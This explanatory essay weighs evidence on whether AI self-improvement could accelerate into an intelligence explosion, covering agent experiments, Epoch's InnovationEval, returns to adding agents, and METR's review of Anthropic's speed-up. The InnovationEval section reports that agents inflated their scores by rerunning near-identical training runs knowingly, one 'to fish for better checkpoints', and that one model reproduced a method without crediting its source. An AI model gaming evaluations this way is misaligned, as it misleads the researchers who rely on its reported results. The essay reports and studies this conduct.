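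*Beneath the Surface* (2026) uses a design that could help identify what limits self-improvement. It runs four methods of improving agents, including Hyperagents, on two coding agents, all with the same language model, GPT-5.4. The methods can change the first agent's source code, but in the second they can change only outer layers such as prompts, skills and configuration. If progress stopped early only in the second agent, its fixed source code would be the likely cause. The language model would be a more likely cause if both agents stopped improving at the same level.

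Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a software problem, which makes its loop much faster. It could complete many cycles in a day, but it changes only the software around the model, and Ord expects the gains from loops of this kind to run out early.

### Agents that edit a training recipe

An agent that changes how a model is trained can get past the limit of a frozen model. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) gave agents control of a 30-billion-parameter model's post-training, the further training after a model has learned from a large body of text. In each of four rounds, eight identical agents started training jobs, fixed failures and evaluated the results. Seven edited the training recipe and the data, exploring different kinds of change. The eighth ran the unchanged baseline, which showed how much scores varied by chance.

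The final model scored 0.86 in a public competition where the top score at the time was 0.87, and it ranked 8th out of about 4,000 entries. The agents had matched very good human competitors at a well-defined training task. But the trained model did not replace the model that ran the agents, so the agents were no better at research in the fourth round than in the first.

The rounds were also unusually separate, since every agent started from the same default training code and nothing carried over from one round to the next. This made the recipes easy to compare, but it also built in diminishing returns. If every round is equally likely to produce the best result, the second round has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the first, the third has a 1 in 3 chance of beating both, and the fourth has a 1 in 4 chance of beating all three. New records become rarer even if there is no limit to how good a recipe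 can be, so a plateau in such a system could come from restarting the search each round.

*EvoTrainer* (2026) describes an agent that trains language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and receives a reward for success. The agent carries lessons from one training run to the next by adding to its evidence, saving useful skills and revising the tools it uses to diagnose problems. People still set up the workspace and approve costly or consequential steps. This process changes both the model in training and the procedure that improves it. For the self-improvement to be fully recursive, the separate language model that runs the agent would also have to improve.

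*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) divides a training recipe among specialist agents. They propose changes, run experiments and share a record of the results, including the failures. A separate evaluator controls the scores, so the agents cannot raise them by changing the test. The agents found effective recipes by combining and transferring known techniques, but proposed nothing as structurally new as the original Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

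Conclusions about specialist agents differ between the two systems. A-Evolve-Training first used separate agents for data, training and evaluation, which handed unfinished work to one another, and found that identical agents worked better. The specialists in the auto-research system shared measured results instead of passing work from one agent to the next. Specialisation may therefore be less of a problem than handovers, in which one agent builds on the previous agent's mistakes.

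Combining known techniques can still produce a lot of progress because there are so many possible combinations. With 20 techniques that can each be included or left out, there are more than a million possible recipes. But gains must eventually stop unless agents add new techniques, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues made a similar argument about coding agents.

### Agents that do the research themselves

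InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI, measures whether agents can find a new technique on their own. Owen and Bye (2026) describe the first results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They chose a recent method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. Two leading models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had not seen the SDPO paper during training. Each received 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and had to invent a post-training method that beat a strong baseline, without internet access.

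Neither method came close to SDPO. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline. But it made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of real time, the figure fell to 15%. The gain seemed to come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely, and their records show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that it was running some of them "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If scores from identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method doesn't improve performance.

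False gains are especially harmful in a self-improvement loop because an agent that accepts a useless method makes the next system more complex without making it better. Owen and Bye concluded that people would have to check all of the agents' research carefully. Checking then becomes a bottleneck, which gets worse as agents produce more results faster. Self-training is limited by the same weakness, since it also depends on reliable ways to recognise a real improvement.

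Owen and Bye also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly recreating the method from memory, without acknowledging its source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. In a separate test, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the difficulty lies partly in turning a known idea into a working experiment.

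InnovationEval can show that these models could not yet replace a successful research team on this task. It measures only one step of the loop, so it cannot show whether returns diminish from one generation of AI to the next. The comparison is also demanding, because SDPO worked well enough for its inventors to publish it, and many human projects with the same budget would fail too. A fairer estimate would compare agents with many human attempts, including the failures. Owen and Bye describe recent progress as exceptionally fast and plan to repeat the test.

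The same agents do better when the goal is narrow. The AI company Prime Intellect tested several models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The baseline took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600, or 21% fewer. Opus 5 and Fable 5 did best, although Fable 5 made no progress on Epoch's test. Both were much better than the others at choosing experiments, running them carefully and interpreting noisy results. But no agent produced a fundamentally new method, and all the successful ingredients resembled published ones.

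If one model stops making progress on the speedrun, replacing it with a better model may restart progress, so the size of the gap between models matters when interpreting a plateau. An experiment that uses the same model throughout cannot show whether this happens, even though replacing the model with a better one is the step that makes self-improvement recursive.

AI agents also produced few new ideas in a much larger experiment. *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*, in Times Higher Education, describes a preprint on 936 agents that worked in human-run laboratories for 12 weeks. People chose broad themes, and the agents chose their own hypotheses and methods, exchanged criticism and wrote 936 studies. In a blind comparison with recent human preprints, the agents' work scored higher for rigour and clarity but lower for novelty and significance. A new method, concept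 or problem setting appeared in 20% of the agents' studies, compared with 89% of the human papers.

If the 20% rate applied to all the studies, about 190 of them would contain something new. Cheap agents could in principle make up for a low rate by writing more papers, if somebody could find the good ones and those were as important as the human discoveries. The lower significance ratings suggest that they were not. Without human direction, the agents mostly studied small models and minor variations on existing tests, so running more of them might produce many similar studies.

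### Adding more agents

The returns from additional agents matter because the case for an intelligence explosion often relies on running millions of AI researchers. In September 2026, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* by Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, estimated that the whole self-improvement loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In an October post on the blog Noahpinion, Naam examined how much agents working in parallel could strengthen it.

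Naam distinguishes speed from the ability to solve harder problems. Many agents can finish a large set of separate jobs much sooner than one agent can. But in the experiments he reviews, adding agents does much less to raise the difficulty of the problems a team can solve. He reads the clearest evidence from larger teams as showing logarithmic returns or worse, and in some cases the gains may stop altogether. He considers the experiments imperfect and would like more data.

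This differs greatly from the assumptions in models of an intelligence explosion. In Forethought's example, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Naam reports that Alan Chan and colleagues assume in a 2026 paper that doubling research labour makes software progress about 2.6 times as fast. That corresponds to a λ of about 1.4 in the research-economics model, where λ is normally at most 1. If the same relationship continued, 100 times as many researchers would make progress about 570 times as fast.

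The model would no longer produce an explosion if research output grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. Suppose software becomes 1,024 times as efficient, so that a fixed set of chips can run about a million agents instead of 1,000. Research output then only doubles. With β at 0.4, further improvements become 16 times as hard to find, so percentage growth falls to about an eighth of its earlier rate. If output instead grows as a power of the number of agents, with λ at 0.6, it rises 64-fold and growth becomes four times as fast.

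Results from small teams are hard to extend to enormous ones. Naam compares measured gains with theoretical ones for 100 agents, then extrapolates both to a billion. The table shows why this is risky. It assumes that each agent independently proposes one idea and the team uses the best. The average idea has a value of 1 in every column, but very good ideas are more common in some columns than in others.

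| Agents | No idea is worth more than 2 | Very good ideas are exponentially rare | Very good ideas are less rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 5.2 | 8.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 14 | 886 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 2.0 | 21 | 28,000 |

Each figure is the average value of the best idea. In the first column, the values of ideas are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and returns quickly level off. In the second, returns grow logarithmically with the number of agents. In the third, the chance that an idea exceeds a given high value is inversely proportional to the square of that value, and returns grow with the square root of the number of agents. The last two columns are almost identical at ten agents but differ by a factor of more than 1,000 at a billion. Experiments with small teams therefore can't establish what a billion agents would do unless researchers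 also know how common exceptional ideas are.

The table overstates the advantage of large teams for two reasons. Copies of one model tend to have similar ideas, so a million copies may be equivalent to far fewer than a million independent attempts. A team also has to recognise its best idea, which the agents in Epoch's test failed to do reliably.

In another respect the table is too pessimistic, because real agents can build on one another's work. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* explains that OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to achieve goals together. Earlier attempts to make agents cooperate had worked poorly. Agents trained this way might keep benefiting from larger teams after agents without such training have levelled off, so results from older systems may underestimate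 what newer ones can do. According to the article, the benefits will probably continue only up to a point, and swarms may be prone to groupthink.

Naam accepts that returns from adding agents can be linear when they work on independent problems, but he expects self-sustaining improvement to need conceptual breakthroughs and doubts that extra agents help much with those. His conclusion is therefore much weaker if the pace of AI progress depends on accumulating many small discoveries rather than on making a few hard ones.

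In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Around 10,000 agents worked at once for 88 hours, or about 100 years of work for a single agent. The result seems to favour large teams, but as Naam points out, the number of agents does not show how much each one contributed. A team of 1,000 might have found the same proof in the same time, or might never have found it. Repeating the run with teams of different sizes, on problems the agents had not already solved, would directly measure the returns from adding agents.

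## What the record of AI research as a whole shows

Experiments usually test one part of the self-improvement loop, while AI companies run the whole loop, using people, chips, data and AI agents. Their record is therefore the best available evidence on whether feedback from AI progress is outpacing the rising difficulty of research. Interpreting that record requires estimates of how quickly AI research gets harder and how much AI now contributes to it.

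### How quickly ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues compared research effort with the progress it produced. They found rising effort and falling research productivity across a range of industries, products and firms, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes. In the best-known example, doubling the density of a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

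The figures for chips are compatible with an intelligence explosion, even though research effort had to rise 18-fold. Density doubled about every two years, which is roughly 20 doublings in four decades, while effort doubled about four times. The returns ratio r for chips would therefore be about five, far above the threshold of 1. If chips had done all the research that improved them, and nothing else had held them back, progress would have accelerated. But people did most of the research, and their numbers grew slowly.

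*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that growth slows in industries from agriculture to semiconductors unless research effort keeps rising, and that studies suggest the same for software and AI algorithms. But these findings describe a fixed research workforce, and the case for an explosion assumes that each improvement enlarges that workforce.

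### Estimates of r for AI software

Eth and Davidson's rough estimate of r for software, 0.5 to 2, falls on both sides of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues show how to make a simple estimate from two growth rates. If software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, then

r = g_A / g_R

where g_A is the growth rate of efficiency and g_R is the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, which gives an r of exactly 1.

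The assumption that research effort triples each year is plausible but rough. Staff numbers at leading labs have grown two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Estimates of efficiency growth vary much more. The table applies the formula to several that Cunningham and colleagues collected, with the same assumption about effort for each. Pretraining is a model's initial training on a large body of text.

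| What the estimate covers | Efficiency growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, an earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of development | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages, a later estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

The record doesn't show whether r is above or below 1. Researchers can't observe software efficiency directly, so they usually calculate it as the progress that computing power doesn't explain. Any error in their estimate of computing power therefore causes an error in their estimate of software efficiency, and since 2024 few companies have published how much computing power they used for their models.

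The formula also requires steady growth, and an accelerating loop would break that condition. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which means the share started at 1% or less. If research effort includes this new input, it has probably not kept growing at its old rate.

### Whether labour can replace computing power

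These estimates treat research effort as a mixture of people, experiments and AI. If chips are fixed, AI can add labour but may not be able to add experiments. One study put researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training models. If labour also accounts for a third of research effort, and the number of useful experiments stays fixed, doubling labour raises total effort by only 26%. Every value of r in the table then falls by two-thirds, the highest to 0.7.

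This is the compute bottleneck in its simplest form, with no allowance for better software that lets the same chips run more experiments.

In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily research labour can substitute for computing power, using changes in the relative price of the two at leading AI companies. If a company switches readily to whichever input gets cheaper, they are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu found that the two substitute well if total computing power is what matters, but hardly at all if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which Whitfill and Wu also worked on, calls these findings inconclusive.

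Companies' spending suggests that experiments matter a great deal. In 2024, only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute went on final training runs, and most of the rest went on experiments. This doesn't prove that experiments would limit a much larger AI workforce, because companies chose their 2024 spending to suit the smaller workforce they had.

A related problem is that some better algorithms only help if there is enough computing power to use them. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that software progress had been faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

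C = min(A, T) × T

where C is the system's capability, A is the quality of its algorithms and T is its training compute. If T is 100, improving A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000. Any further improvement in A does nothing until T grows. In this case, automating software research would bring one burst of progress and then a plateau.

But the preference for large models may result from cheap chips. Labs expected to have more computing power every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that work at a large scale. If computing power stopped growing, they would look for methods that use it better. Past progress can't show how well that search would go.

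A controlled experiment would be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, though they note this would be expensive. Using AI labour instead of people would cost less. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

### How much AI helps researchers

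Measurements of AI's contribution to research disagree widely. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which AI made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. When some of the same developers took part again later, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time they needed by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For newly recruited developers, the estimated reduction was only 4%. METR thinks AI probably sped up developers in late 2025, and warns that the true effect could be much larger among the developers and tasks missing from the trial.

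People's own estimates are far higher. In a METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic staff said they were about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview, an advanced model from April 2026. The company also said its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that given this increase and standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

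Self-reports deserve little weight, since developers in METR's earlier trial misjudged how AI affected their own work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research part of an Anthropic risk report. It criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that the results were weak evidence about the level of risk.

Even an accurate figure for how much AI speeds up individuals would not give its effect on a whole company. If AI makes 40% of a company's research 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then by Amdahl's law the company's research overall becomes about 1.6 times as fast.

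### Whether the loop is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues combine these pieces in an estimate of the whole loop's strength. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue with no growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute. In their model, it requires

return to research × research gain from capability × capability gain from software > 1

The analysis sets r, the return to research, at 1. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across existing models, a 1% increase in computing power is associated with an increase of about 0.065 ECI points. The analysis assumes that a 1% improvement in software has the same effect, which makes the third factor 6.5 in its units.

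The middle factor must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point.

To see whether AI meets this condition, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Early in the period between the two releases, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, the average gain is about 9% per point. The loop's total strength is then about 0.6, and they conclude that feedback is not currently strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. They think four is very likely an overestimate, which would make the loop weaker.

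Naam estimated in September that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger, which corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. A loop with a strength of 0.6 would have to be only 1.7 times stronger.

The conclusion that the loop is too weak is sensitive to the estimate of software efficiency growth. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as the highest estimate in the table implies, r is about 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7% per point, so the estimated 9% would be enough.

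The gain per point could also have risen recently, which an average wouldn't show. If AI added nothing to productivity over the first eight points and quadrupled it over the last eight, the gain over the last eight would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

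An acceleration in AI progress could be narrow. AI might become very good at the tasks that speed up AI research, many of which are easy to check, without improving as much at other work. Software efficiency would then improve faster, while the effect on the economy lagged behind.

Their main estimate leaves out the loop in which better AI pays for more chips and data. They expect this loop to be slower than the software loop, but it could make the overall feedback stronger.

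### Earlier accelerations

AI progress has sped up before, when AI was doing much less of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures, apparently from 2024, when companies began releasing models that reason before they answer. It adds that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

METR's time horizons show a similar change. They originally doubled about every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, or roughly tenfold growth a year. It also forecasts a return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. METR's current tasks can no longer measure the best models well enough to test that forecast.

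A new method can therefore make progress much faster without any self-sustaining feedback. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic gave this kind of explanation for a later rise in its scores, around Claude Mythos Preview, which it credited to human research advances. The same summary points out that a model's score reflects the work that went into building it. Any help the model gives in building the next one shows up only in later scores.

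### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's estimates of how much its progress had sped up rose during the autumn. The system card, a technical report released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7 times.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate of 1.9, which uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. thezvi accepts that the public models' scores alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with progress at the old rate before and after it. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out because their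 scores keep rising along the steeper line.

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for internal models, records of software efficiency and training compute, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews.

The statistical range of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty in the index. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The earlier period includes the first reasoning models, so their arrival does not explain the difference. But METR noted that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

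Suppose Anthropic's progress has sped up from 1 to 1.9. If AI accounts for 80% of the added 0.9, as METR tentatively estimated, then without AI the speed would be about 1.2. AI therefore makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The same calculation gives 1.2 times if the true current speed is 1.3, and 2.1 times if it is 3.

METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute and data, and found none that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This is evidence against an early slowdown, but METR was not confident in its conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

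Some readers went further than METR did. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy. thezvi also quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude would lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Todd's forecast is about the share of work AI does, which could keep rising even if each further gain in AI's abilities sped up progress by less.

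### Objections to METR's estimate

The most serious objection is that outsiders cannot check the evidence. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose where its conclusions depended on the removed evidence, but it acknowledged that readers have to trust its judgement more than they should.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, and so worsen the risks. This is a reasonable argument for withholding technical details, but a weaker one for withholding broad totals, such as the share of spending that goes on AI agents, which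 Cunningham and colleagues think companies could safely publish.

Researchers who saw the hidden evidence did not all agree about it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret what they had seen. Publishing the evidence would let others test METR's reasoning, but it might not settle the question.

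METR's independence partly answers concerns about bias. It takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. According to thezvi, the result also surprised METR's team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration. It was also higher than the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected, which was a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

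Anthropic has a stronger interest in the answer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* reports that the company filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company describes "closing the loop" of self-improvement in the filing as central to its business and says it will lose to rivals if it fails. Evidence that the loop is getting stronger could appeal to investors but could also bring closer scrutiny from regulators, so the company's incentives are mixed.

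Another objection concerns informal polls of Anthropic's staff. Users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the figure they had given for an earlier model a few months before. The threshold that Cunningham and colleagues set is a 15% rise in productivity per index point, which doubles productivity in about five points. The poll answers would therefore meet it if the newer model scored less than five points higher than the earlier one. But METR treated the polls as very weak evidence and based its main estimate on benchmark scores. The polls matter more for explaining the acceleration than for estimating its size.

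Computing power is harder to dismiss because training compute was still growing, though no faster than before. Across the industry, the training compute of leading models has risen four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Anthropic has now committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to thezvi. METR's result therefore shows only that progress accelerated while outside inputs kept increasing, not that the acceleration was self-sustaining.

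The money for new chips comes partly from selling better AI, so supporters of the explosion view can fairly count some of this growth as part of a wider feedback loop. But a lot of the money also comes from investors, who provide it because of what they expect AI to earn later. That funding could shrink quickly if their expectations changed, even if AI kept getting better at research.

### What a second measurement would have to show

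The pace of progress can double once even if the feedback loop will soon fade. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and it can happen when AI helps with only part of the work.

Suppose the cost of training a model has two equal parts, and researchers halve each part every year. AI then makes progress on one part four times as fast, so that part's cost falls 16-fold a year instead of twofold. In the first year, the total cost falls 3.6-fold, which is 1.8 halvings instead of one. By the end of that year, however, the part that AI isn't speeding up accounts for almost 90% of the remaining cost.

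The table compares this case with two others that look the same in the first year. The figures are multiples of the old pace.

| Year | AI speeds up half of the work | AI speeds up all of the work by a fixed amount | The speed-up compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 10.5 |

In the fading case, AI remains four times as fast as people at its half of the work, so staff would still report large productivity gains after the company's overall pace had returned to normal.

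A second measurement would therefore have to show a pace well above 1.9 times the original rate. A result close to 1.9 would fit the fixed speed-up, and a lower one would suggest that the loop was fading. If the two measurements were independent and each as uncertain as METR's first, the pace would have to rise by about another 55%, to nearly three times the original rate, before chance became an unlikely explanation. Using the same baseline for both would reduce the rise needed, because errors in the baseline would partly cancel out.

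A further rise alone would not show that the loop sustains itself, since spending might have caused it. Evaluators would need to record how much staff, training compute and experimental compute had grown, and estimate how fast progress would have been without that growth. They would also need to check whether each additional index point added more to research productivity than the last. The loop could accelerate without extra spending if the gain per point were steady and above the threshold, but if the gain were falling, even a very fast year might be close to the peak rate of progress.

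McCandlish said on 5 November that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace. An analysis of the same models could show more about what caused the speed-up, but a second measurement would require models that Anthropic trains after October 2026.
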